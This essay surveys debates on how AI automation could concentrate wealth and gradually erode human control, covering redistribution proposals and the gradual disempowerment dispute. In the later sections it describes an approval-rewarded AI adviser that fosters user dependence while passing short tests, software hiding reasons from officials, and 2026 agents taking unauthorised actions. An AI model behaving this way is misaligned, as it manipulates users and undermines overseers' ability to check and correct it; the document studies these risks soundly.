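Talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Blue Origin had much more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX has achieved far more. Rich people have trouble recognising the best engineers, and the best engineers often care about things other than pay. If machines could do the engineering, anyone with enough money could run as many copies of the best machine engineer as they liked.

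Automating all work would help people who already had money and remove the main way others get it. A clever person with no capital can now become rich or influential through her work. If her work were worth nothing, her position would depend on what she or her parents owned when work was automated. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, includes a version of this argument. In the best case, everyone would live well in something like a much richer Norway, but nobody could change their place in it.

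In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. When rich people bought more hammers, each hammer became less useful because there weren't enough workers to use them, so returns on capital fell and wages rose. But robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, so nothing would stop wealth from concentrating.

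Wealth is already much less equal than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of those shares, and the bottom half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all.

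The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to do badly as an investment under automation, because it doesn't help produce computers or robots. The land under it may not help much either, because its value comes mostly from being near other people. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

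Even people who started with equal wealth would become unequal if they saved at different rates. Suppose two groups each own 100 and earn 8% a year. One group spends three of those eight percentage points and reinvests the rest, while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years the spenders have about 1,147 and the savers about 4,690. The spenders' share of the total has fallen from half to about 20%, and after a century it is below 6%.

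The spenders are more than eleven times richer than when they started, even though their share has shrunk. It shrinks this much only because their spending grows with their wealth. If they spent 3 units every year instead of 3% of what they owned, they would still hold about 39% after 50 years, and their share would settle close to that level. People who own assets at the start could therefore keep much of their share if they didn't spend more as they got richer.

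A gap in returns has the same effect as a gap in saving. When Trammell and Patel wrote their essay, an American couldn't invest directly in Musk's AI company through an ordinary retirement account, but the sultan of Oman could. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to bring machines and know-how to workers who lack them.

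### Objections to the inequality argument

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital would take all income (*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, 2026). He points out that people keep building machines only while the return covers the machines' loss of value and makes it worth waiting for the money. He puts the reward for waiting at 3–5% a year. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value in a year, largely because a better model comes out. Each new machine would then have to earn at least 33% a year, however many machines already existed. If the return fell below that, people would stop adding machines, perhaps when capital was receiving 70% or 80% of all income.

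This is a good objection to the prediction that labour's share will reach zero, but it makes less difference to inequality. If capital received 80% of income and its ownership were as concentrated as that of American shares today, the richest tenth would receive about three-quarters of all income. Replacing lost wages would be easier, though, because workers would still earn something. In an economy producing 200, they would earn 40 and need only another 20.

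Others ask why inequality would matter if everyone were rich. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, says he would be delighted to have a thousand times what he has now, with no ageing or death, even if other people owned galaxies. He accepts that large fortunes can buy political power and thinks this is a good reason to worry about them. Other people's wealth would harm you only if they used it to influence the law that sets your income.

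He also thinks Trammell and Patel assume away the most important problems. In their scenario, people remain the main owners of capital, keep control of their decisions and live under a system that protects property at any scale. If machines could own things, he expects they would end up with all the capital because they would make the best investments.

### Basic income and the taxes behind it

The simplest way to replace wages is a basic income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of the main proposals, reports that no country has yet adopted one permanently.

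A fixed basic income shrinks as a share of the economy as the economy grows. A payment of 50 is a quarter of an economy that produces 200. If the payment stayed at 50 while the economy grew by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation, it would be less than 1% of output after 20 years. The payment could rise automatically with capital income, but Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for slower increases.

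The other is who pays. Growiec and colleagues compare the possible taxes with a model in which production needs both machines and instructions:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is output, and K is physical capital, including chips and robots. H is human thinking, and AI is software that assists or replaces it. Machines and instructions are not much use without each other. As in Restrepo's model, people's share of income falls towards zero once machines can do all the essential tasks.

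In the model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of chips and robots rather than the owners of the software, because software becomes abundant and cheap while hardware stays scarce. Suppose a factory has a hundred robots and a program that can run any number of them. Adding a robot increases output, but adding another copy of the program doesn't. The result assumes that income roughly follows each input's contribution to output, but a firm with the only good program could charge a high price for it indefinitely.

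A token tax is one popular proposal. Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) suggest adding a percentage to the bill. At 10%, a company that charged $1 for its model's output would owe the government 10 cents. Cloud computing firms would check the token count, because AI companies can misreport it. The money would go to the country where people use the model, so countries without data centres would also get some revenue.

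Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A student who asked a chatbot for help with an essay would pay the tax, but an insurance company that replaced its clerks with AI agents presumably would not, because it would be buying them for its business. The tax would therefore miss much of the AI use that had taken away people's wages.

Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could reduce inequality even more than a capital tax in the short run, because AI ownership is so concentrated. The effect later fades as software's share of income falls. This is consistent with Irwin and colleagues' proposal, which is meant for a period when people's share of income is falling but people still do most of the consuming.

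A tax on land or energy is harder to avoid, because land can't be moved abroad. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for no more than about 5% of income. In an economy producing 200, taxing away all the income from natural resources would raise at most about 10 of the 50 that workers need.

Consumption taxes can raise more. A constant rate doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think such taxes could raise most of the revenue needed during the transition. The taxes would fail if machines used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more machines for their own use.

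That leaves taxes on capital, which become more effective in the model as capital's share of income rises. A well-known problem is that investors can shift their money to countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. He can't easily move his factories, but he can put all his new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, the other country will have twice as much of his capital in about a decade. If automation raised the return to 100%, this would take at most a year.

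An agreement among all countries would solve this problem, but Albrecht points out that savers could still respond to a tax by spending their money instead of investing it. If they want 4% after tax and the tax rate is 50%, nobody will build a machine that earns less than 8%. With fewer machines, workers will produce less and their wages will fall. In the standard model that Albrecht uses, the tax falls on workers rather than owners in the long run.

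His argument is strongest during the transition, when most people still have wages to lose and returns may be close to the least that savers will accept. It is weaker under the full automation that Trammell and Patel describe. If machines returned 20% a year, a 50% tax on that return would leave owners 10%, and they would still want to build more. The economy would grow more slowly, but people without capital would have an income. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth to limit inequality. They add that redistribution should become easier in one respect, because a government would no longer need to reward people for working hard.

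In the recent proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Growiec and colleagues discuss, governments cap the total number of robots and AI chips and auction permits for them. Everyone receives a share of the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". This works much like a capital tax, but it is harder to evade because owners pay before they build anything they could hide.

### Shares and computing power for everyone

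A government could instead give people part of the capital, which economists call universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues describe a version in which large firms give some of their shares to a public fund, and every citizen gets an equal stake. The income would grow with the capital, so nobody would have to argue each year about raising it. If a firm threatened to move abroad, the fund could base the firm's contribution on its sales in the country.

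The table gives the conclusions of Growiec and colleagues in simplified form. It assumes that each tax pays for a basic income.

| | Effect on income inequality during the transition | Effect under full automation | Ownership of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Possibly large at first, then fading | Almost none | Stays concentrated |
| Land or energy tax | Modest | Modest | Stays concentrated |
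| Consumption tax | Modest | Modest | Stays concentrated |
| Capital tax | Reduces it | Reduces it greatly | Stays concentrated |
| Permits for robots and chips | Reduces it | Reduces it greatly, with less evasion | Stays concentrated |
| Shares for everyone | Reduces it | Reduces it greatly | Spreads |

In the extreme case, either a 100% tax on capital income or an equal division of all shares would give everyone the same income. Under the tax, a few people would own the machines and everyone else would rely on the government to collect the money. With equal shares, each citizen would own part of the machines herself.

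Ownership gives people some power only if they keep it and can use it. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, often because they needed the cash, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry. Growiec and colleagues therefore think people should not be able to sell or accumulate their basic capital. But owners who can't sell lose one of the few ways small shareholders can protest. They could still vote, though Vanguard's figures suggest that few small investors take much interest in voting.

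A fund that voted everyone's shares together would have more influence. To supply the 50 that workers need, it would have to own about 26% of the capital. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2021 that large American companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year. If a fund took 2.5% of the remaining private shares each year and kept them, it would reach 26% in about twelve years. In Britain, where a company needs three-quarters of the votes to change its constitution, a 26% holding could block such a change. But citizens would have this power only to the extent that they controlled whoever ran the fund.

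Altman later suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of the computing power that runs an advanced AI model and could use it, sell it or give it away. In Growiec and colleagues' model, chips stay scarce, so this share would be a good thing to own. Citizens could also pool their computing power to investigate their government or write a better budget, which they couldn't easily do with a monthly payment. But the chips would sit in a data centre run by someone else, who could switch them off.

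Governments have done little so far in comparison. A 2025 American law puts $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% a year, this would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. The same year, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a token tax of about 3% of revenue. On revenue of $100 billion, it would raise roughly $9 for each American. These schemes could grow, and raising an existing payment is easier than creating one, but at these rates neither would come close to replacing anyone's wage.

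Alaska has the best-known public fund that pays everyone. It invests part of the state's oil revenue, and residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a large deficit, vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut it from more than $2,000 to $1,022 a person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. Residents could vote the governor out, and he didn't serve a second term, but they didn't get the missing money, about $1,000 each, back.

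Trammell and Patel think people could keep a say in such decisions even if nobody needed their work, because power can also come from the ability to destroy things. They argue that a society could deliberately keep some form of power widely spread, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym. They have in mind something less dangerous than letting citizens threaten the rich with home-made viruses, which they don't recommend. A reader of their essay objects that a virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. A government that feared its citizens might also prefer to have fewer of them, or to watch them more closely.

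### The index-fund reply

A more optimistic reply is that people can stay in charge without these schemes because they already own the capital. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who will be human. These owners wouldn't need to be clever, because they could have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%.

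Davidson accepts that this income could go to a small fraction of humanity. He argues only that some people would remain in control. Even if he is right, that is little comfort to someone with no shares unless the owners or the government choose to pay her.

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that even the owners would keep their position. He relies partly on Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which considers the hope that humanity could live off an AI economy as rentiers. Kulveit takes from it that rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital. An index fund buys what is already in its index, and the people or machines closest to a new industry know about it first.

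Suppose listed companies are worth 90 and grow by 5% a year, while new private ones are worth 10 and grow by 15%. After 30 years, the listed companies are worth 389 and the private ones 662. Someone who invested only in listed companies is more than four times richer, but those companies' share of the total value has fallen from 90% to 37%. Some of the private firms would join the stock market before then, so the example exaggerates the effect. The later they joined, the less of their growth he would share.

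David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the wealth it created. This counts against both the index-fund reply and the prediction that existing wealth would fix everyone's position for good. The aristocrats stayed comfortable for a long time, which roughly fits the reply's claim about income, but they gradually lost control of the country.

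Davidson answers that people would not have to hold an index fund. Their AI advisers could look for promising new firms, as venture capitalists do now. This seems right if the advisers are loyal and ordinary people are allowed to buy the same investments as everyone else. The growth of private firms gives some reason to doubt that ordinary people will have that access.

Kulveit also argues that capital income and taxes both depend on the state, so a society that lived on them would rely on it more than one that lived on wages. Davidson objects that people's property already depends entirely on the state. That is true, but someone who loses her savings today can earn more. Full automation would leave everyone as exposed as an 80-year-old who loses her pension and usually can't earn the money back.

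Kulveit adds that collecting money in somebody's name doesn't give that person any say in how it is spent. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its medieval predecessors collected money that the king could largely spend as he liked, but the present king has almost no influence over how tax revenue is spent. A basic income fund might likewise operate in the people's name long after they had stopped directing it.

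### A title that others enforce

All these instruments give people a legal claim to a payment, a share or an hour of computing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, mocks the idea that a superintelligent machine would respect such claims. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he compares it to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Growiec and colleagues also consider a scenario in which machines disregard human property and set people's incomes as they please, perhaps at zero. They accept that none of the policies they survey would work in that scenario.

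The objection holds even without a superintelligent machine, because governments have often taken property from groups that couldn't defend it. Supporters of private property can answer that property is safest when powerful people rely on the same rules. A large shareholder who lets the government cancel small shareholders' shares has reason to fear for his own. This does offer some protection, and it is a reason to prefer ordinary shares to a special payment that only people without capital receive. But it works only if the powerful believe they could be next, and governments usually prevent that fear by taking from groups that others regard as different from themselves.

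In 1972 Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, expelled most of the country's Asian population and gave their shops and factories to his supporters. They had owned a large part of the economy, and Uganda badly needed their skills, but neither protected them. Many arrived in Britain with almost nothing and rebuilt their lives because people there would pay them to work. Under full automation, people who lost what they owned could not start again this way.

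## Whether control can be lost by delegation, with nobody seizing it

People could lose control of a society without anyone taking it from them, unlike in Uganda in 1972, when everyone knew who was taking the shops and factories. Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies, governments and individuals might hand one decision after another to machines, usually for sensible reasons, until people could no longer change where society was heading.

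Suppose a government department with 2,000 officials pays everyone a basic income. It lets software answer letters, then assess claims, then propose the yearly increase, and each change saves money and reduces mistakes. Ten years later 40 officials remain, and they sign whatever the software proposes. If the payment then falls behind the cost of housing, the minister may want to correct it but find nobody who can tell her why it happened or what would happen if she overruled the software. Nobody has seized control, and the software may be doing exactly what the department asked.

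### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims, which run roughly as follows.

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
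4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Money buys political influence, for example, which can bring in more money.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

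A tax office illustrates the difference between explicit and implicit influence. Citizens use explicit influence when they vote for a party that promises to change the tax rules. They also have implicit influence, which no constitution mentions, because the office's employees live in the same towns, pay the same taxes and may be slow to carry out an order they find absurd.

Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit influence because they have never lived without it. For the same reason, nobody knows how much it matters. If the public's control today comes mostly from votes and laws, a society could automate its tax office and lose little of that control. But if votes and laws work only because people at every level carry them out with some sympathy for the public, elections might achieve much less once machines ran the office.

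The fourth claim is that machines might also be better than people at doing harm. A company that sells a gambling app already earns most from customers who can't stop. Some of its designers may feel uneasy about this and hold back a little. Software with a revenue target could try thousands of versions of the app and keep whichever one people found hardest to stop using.

None of the six claims requires a machine that seeks power, so the argument differs from most warnings about AI, in which a system deceives its makers and breaks free. It also differs from the argument about leverage, in which an elite realizes it no longer needs to treat people well. Even if everyone means well, their combined choices could still leave people without control. The last claim is the most speculative, since people could lose most of their influence without starving. But someone who lives on a basic income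 would have reason to worry well before starvation was a risk.

### Repairs that shift the burden

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems can spread harm as easily as they can correct it. The state can tax the owners of machines if the economy stops providing for people, and a free press can expose a state that goes wrong. But for decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking.

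They also argue that a repair may only move the problem somewhere else.

| Repair | What it relies on | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| The state shares out income from machines | A state that answers to its citizens | Citizens depend on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes |
| The state regulates what machines write and broadcast | The same | The state gains power over what citizens hear about it |
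| Citizens vote directly on more questions | Citizens who form their own opinions | Whoever shapes opinion gains power over the state |

The last row matters because Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to lose a check on harmful movements. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That check disappears if machines can write, recommend and read most of what circulates. In an early, fairly harmless example from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. Users posted these conversations online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

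The argument shows that repairs can backfire, but not that they must. A population with money, reliable news and a working parliament could use each of them to protect the others, and many countries start from roughly that position. Tom Davidson, who thinks people could stay rich by having AI systems invest for them, asked why the three systems wouldn't then keep each other healthy. An answer needs some pressure that pushes all three in the same direction, which Kulveit and colleagues find in competition. Firms fear cheaper rivals, states fear stronger ones, and individuals who refuse to use AI fall behind those who don't.

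### Competitors who check less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to companies that let machines work without it. They add that minimum-wage laws and social security contributions apply to human workers but not to software.

For example, suppose software can prepare a tax return for $1, and an accountant's time to check it costs $20. One return in a hundred contains an error that costs $3,000, so unchecked errors cost an average of $30 a return. If the accountant catches every error, checking is worthwhile, because a checked return costs $21 in total and an unchecked one costs an average of $31. But if clients trace only one error in ten back to the firm, a firm that doesn't check pays $1 a return for the software and an average of $3 in compensation. It can charge $10 and make a profit, while a firm that checks loses money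 at any price below $21.

If the law made firms pay for all their errors, the careful firm would win. So competition drives out checking mainly when somebody else bears the harm from mistakes. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) similarly argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that firms which use unchecked AI keep the gains and pass much of the risk to everyone else, and they want liability laws to correct this. But such laws need somebody who can find the errors and prove where they came from, which is itself a kind of checking.

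Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of checking the result. The first falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. For the second they give a formula:

cost of checking = wage × delay ÷ experience

The delay is how long it takes to discover a mistake. A programmer learns within moments that a line of code won't run, but an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad bet. Experience shortens the delay, because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. Checking can still become more expensive, though, if experts are scarce. Suppose a checker who earns $50 an hour faces a delay of ten hours, so the check costs $500. An expert with five times the experience needs only two hours. The check costs $400 if she charges $200 an hour, but $600 if scarcity lets her charge $300.

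Catalini and colleagues divide all work according to these two costs. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| | People can afford to check | People can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Machines do it and people check, as with a short piece of code | Machines do it and nobody really checks, as with a 40-year pension plan |
| Hard to automate | People do it and others check, as with a roof repair | People do it and others trust them, as with the choice of a long research programme |

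The dangerous work is in the top right, where a machine can do the job for almost nothing and nobody can tell whether it did it well. Catalini and colleagues think this category will grow, because automation keeps getting cheaper while people think no faster than before. They suggest that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because people can judge the results in seconds.

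Their model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how fast the category will grow. Much also depends on how easy checking can become. A solved sudoku takes much less effort to check than to solve, and Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools could let experts see problems they would otherwise miss.

People will be tempted to check one AI system's work with another, which helps less when both systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each system misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, only one error in a hundred gets past both. If they learned from the same data and miss the same errors, one in ten still gets through, and people will trust the result more because two systems approved it.

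### Fewer beginners

Accountants learn to spot a bad tax return partly by preparing hundreds of ordinary ones. Once software does that work, firms have little reason to employ beginners, and fewer people will later have the experience to check the software. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In their model, people gain expertise at a rate that depends on both study and practice:

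new expertise = δ × study^γ × practice^(1 − γ)

Here δ is the speed of learning, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far a subject can be learned from books. If γ is one half and practice falls to a quarter of its old level, people gain expertise half as fast unless they study four times as much. If practice falls to zero, they gain no expertise however much they study. Existing expertise also fades over time, so a profession has to keep training people to maintain its level of expertise.

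The damage could take decades to show. Suppose 1,000 people enter a profession each year and stay for 30 years, so it has 30,000 members. Ten years after it stops recruiting, it would still have 20,000 members, with more experience on average, and would still seem able to check the machines. After another 20 years, it would have no members. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because a firm that trains beginners may lose them to a rival that doesn't. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI, which fits their account, though companies can have other reasons to hire fewer young people.

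Experts who remain may also help to replace themselves. Every time the accountant corrects a return, she creates an example that the next version of the software can learn from. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. The software learns from her corrections only about the errors she notices. If it learned to avoid every kind of error, the process would be harmless, and even welcome.

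Their main remedy is simulated practice. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, although most will never have one in flight, and a society could pay people to practise checking machines in a similar way. The formula adds simulated practice to real practice, but gives it less weight the less realistic it is.

Hobbies could help here as well. People who audited the public accounts for enjoyment would preserve a skill that no employer would pay for. They would still need access to the accounts, and someone in authority who was required to listen when they found a mistake.

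### Advice that people stop questioning

The minister in charge of the basic income could keep her right to decide and still lose control, by getting used to agreeing with what AI systems advise. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how one person might lose control by delegating. The example is a driver who starts using an app for directions and stops checking it because it is usually right. A year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone. She still wants to go to the same places and is free to ignore the app, but she has lost the habit of overruling it.

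In the model, reliance is the fraction of her decisions that follow the advice, and it changes after every message:

next reliance = (1 − d) × reliance + h × (1 − reliance)

Here h is how strongly each message encourages reliance, and d is how quickly reliance fades each round. If h is 1% and d is zero, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 14% of the time after 15 messages and 63% of the time after 100. If d is also 1%, the rate levels off at 50%.

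Oberman then asks what an adviser would do if its makers rewarded it for users' approval. In each round it can give the most useful answer, or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more dependent. In his example, the second kind of answer immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points. It also raises reliance by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 points of approval in every later round because people who rely on an adviser question it less. If the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before, the first such answer takes 15 further rounds to make up for the lost approval. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to give only useful answers in a conversation of 15 rounds, but to encourage dependence in one of 16. With no limit on length, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser would encourage dependence for 64 rounds, until the user followed it nearly half the time, and then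 go back to useful answers.

An inspector who tested this adviser before its release might find nothing wrong, because no single message does much harm and the adviser behaves well in short tests. Oberman shows that a limit on reliance would reduce the damage if someone outside the conversation could enforce it, and that wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove its reason to encourage dependence. Neither measure would undo decisions that people had already made on its advice. He leaves skill loss out of the model, but notes that a memory wipe wouldn't restore lost skills.

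The model is probably too pessimistic in one respect. The user either follows the adviser's suggestion or does what she would have done anyway, so she can never use the advice to think of something better. A good minister might read three recommendations, see what was wrong with all of them and choose a fourth option. Oberman also describes one person and one adviser, not a society. But he points out that the institutions expected to enforce a limit on reliance are made up of people who use such advisers themselves.

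### What real conversations show

The best evidence on how people use AI advice comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, in one week of December 2025. Two of its four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations and assess whether each could distort the user's beliefs, replace her moral judgments, or lead her to hand over decisions that ought to reflect her own values. The models rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

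| What the models found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |

The other two severe risks were rarer than the risk of distorted beliefs, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. In some of the worst cases, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that spies or relatives were conspiring against them. In others, people sent romantic messages the assistant had written for them and immediately regretted it. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total.

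These rates are low, but many people use chatbots. If people held 100 million such conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The true rate could be higher, because users may never return to the chat to say that they regret something, and the first round of screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. It could also be lower, because false alarms matter a lot when something is this rare. If the models wrongly reported a severe risk in one conversation in 2,000, these mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers found that more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but that is a loose test on a scale with only four levels.

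The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. They couldn't determine why. New models appeared at about that time, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

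People gave these risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that dependence can win approval, although conversations in which users had visibly acted against their values got lower ratings than average. The researchers then tested a model like those developers use to score answers during training. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest had little effect on how common disempowering answers were. So at least that part of the training neither strongly encouraged dependence nor prevented it.

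The study can't show whether society is losing control. It covers consumers of one company's chatbot, one conversation at a time, and leaves out how ministries, banks and newspapers use AI. Its definition of disempowerment is also narrower than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A person counts as empowered if she sees her situation accurately, judges it by her own values and acts on them, which even a prisoner can do. Even if every conversation met this standard, people could still have no influence over their government.

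Losing a skill does not in itself count as losing control, either. The researchers give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. That seems reasonable for one traveller, but if nobody in a country could navigate without satellites, the whole country would depend on whoever ran them.

### Davidson's objection and Kulveit's replies

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment also require either misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their owners and users don't share, or a few people holding power over everyone else.

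If the minister's software is both very capable and faithful to her, she can ask why the payment has fallen behind the cost of housing, get an honest answer in words she understands, and have the software raise the payment. Software that hides the reason from her is misaligned, but if she is told the reason and doesn't care, the problem is the minister. Davidson adds that the people who run states and companies have strong reasons to keep their power, so they would presumably notice if they were losing it and change the systems' goals.

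This objection is serious because it suggests that losing skills matters less than it seems. Someone with a faithful adviser can find out what is happening, act on her own preferences and reverse a decision later, even if she can't do the calculations herself. Most people already rely on doctors this way without becoming helpless.

Kulveit replied by asking whom the software would be faithful to. He expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution rather than whoever leads it. He thinks the head of a large organisation is often more its servant than its master. Software that served the payments department might aim to stay within budget and avoid lawsuits, as the department always had, and a change of minister would make little difference. He sees a dilemma for any government. If its systems are loyal to the state as a whole, officials end up approving whatever the systems propose.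 If they are loyal to one person, such as the president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship, which the rest of the state and its citizens would fight.

Davidson asked in response how government systems could come to serve the state, bypassing the people in charge, without anyone noticing. He also asked why systems that did serve the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, which include protecting its people.

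Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit accepts that gradual disempowerment would require misalignment if an aligned AI is one that serves what humanity would want on reflection. He denies that it would if "aligned" has its ordinary meaning, that the AI does roughly what its developer wants. The payments department example partly supports him, since the software could obey every instruction while the instructions served nobody very well. But Davidson is right that a faithful system would make the problem much easier to discover and correct.

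Their main disagreement is about whether the people in charge would correct it in time. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they stay rich and powerful for a lifetime and the machines take over afterwards. Leaders who refused would lose ground to those who accepted. Even if all of them saw the danger, they might not agree on how to divide the benefits of cooperating. Davidson accepted that competition could push people into handing power to systems that weren't aligned well enough, and he softened his original claim.

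They also disagreed about culture. Davidson expects people to keep control of it as long as they have most of the money and own the machines that produce it. Kulveit objected that economists usually take people's tastes as given, whereas culture creates them. He mentioned that people in India and Pakistan with hardly any money run anonymous accounts that influence political debate among far richer Americans. Davidson could answer that future machines, unlike those people, would have human owners. But as long as a company that competes for attention is profitable, its shareholders may never ask what its machines are telling people.

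If Davidson is right, it would matter less to keep officials who can do the department's work by hand, and more to make sure that AI systems are honest and that no small group commands them. For someone who lives on a basic income, a small group in command could be as bad as no one in command.

### Resistance

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people in these scenarios behave like onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways a loss of influence could reinforce itself but, in his view, none that would slow it down. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.

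Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect machines to replace them may organise while employers and governments still need them. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This matters for the argument about leverage, because people who organise early still have some.

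He also expects people who lose work to AI to organise more effectively than the Luddites did, since many will be highly skilled professionals. American screenwriters have already gone on strike partly over the use of AI. Others will depend on the AI industry for their living and defend it, so he foresees a conflict between the two groups rather than a smooth decline. And he doubts the whole world would go the same way, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

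Kulveit and colleagues do consider some forms of resistance, including mandatory human oversight, limits on what AI systems may own and higher taxes on income from AI. But they expect these measures to delay the loss of control at best, because companies will try harder to evade a rule the more it costs them. They also think that police equipped with AI could stop unrest before it spread. So they assume that resistance would usually fail, and Jedlička doesn't show that it would succeed. He concedes that machine-breaking had only short-lived direct effects, that today's protests are too small to stop AI, and that a failed revolt can strengthen whatever it was meant to overthrow.

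Differences between countries might not settle the matter either. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One automates cautiously and grows by 4% a year, while the other hands everything to machines and grows by 8%. After 25 years, the cautious country's economy is only 39% as large as the other's. But its people are more than two and a half times as rich as they were and still run their own affairs, so they might accept the slower growth. Whether they could keep running their own affairs would depend on what the larger country wanted from them.

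Kulveit uses the English monarchy to illustrate how formal power can become empty, and the example gives some support to each side. As Jedlička would expect, the monarchs fought to keep their power, but they lost. Parliament had Charles I executed in 1649, and James II fled abroad in 1688.

### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 tested Jedlička's argument on a small scale. AI agents took actions nobody had authorised, and some developers responded by pausing part of their training. The heads of some AI companies also called for the whole industry to slow down.

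Jedlička seems to be right that people will react early and won't simply watch. The calls for restraint came from people who profit from AI, before anyone had built the systems they feared most. The pauses also show that developers could still stop and were sometimes willing to lose time, so any forecast in which competition always prevents this is too simple.

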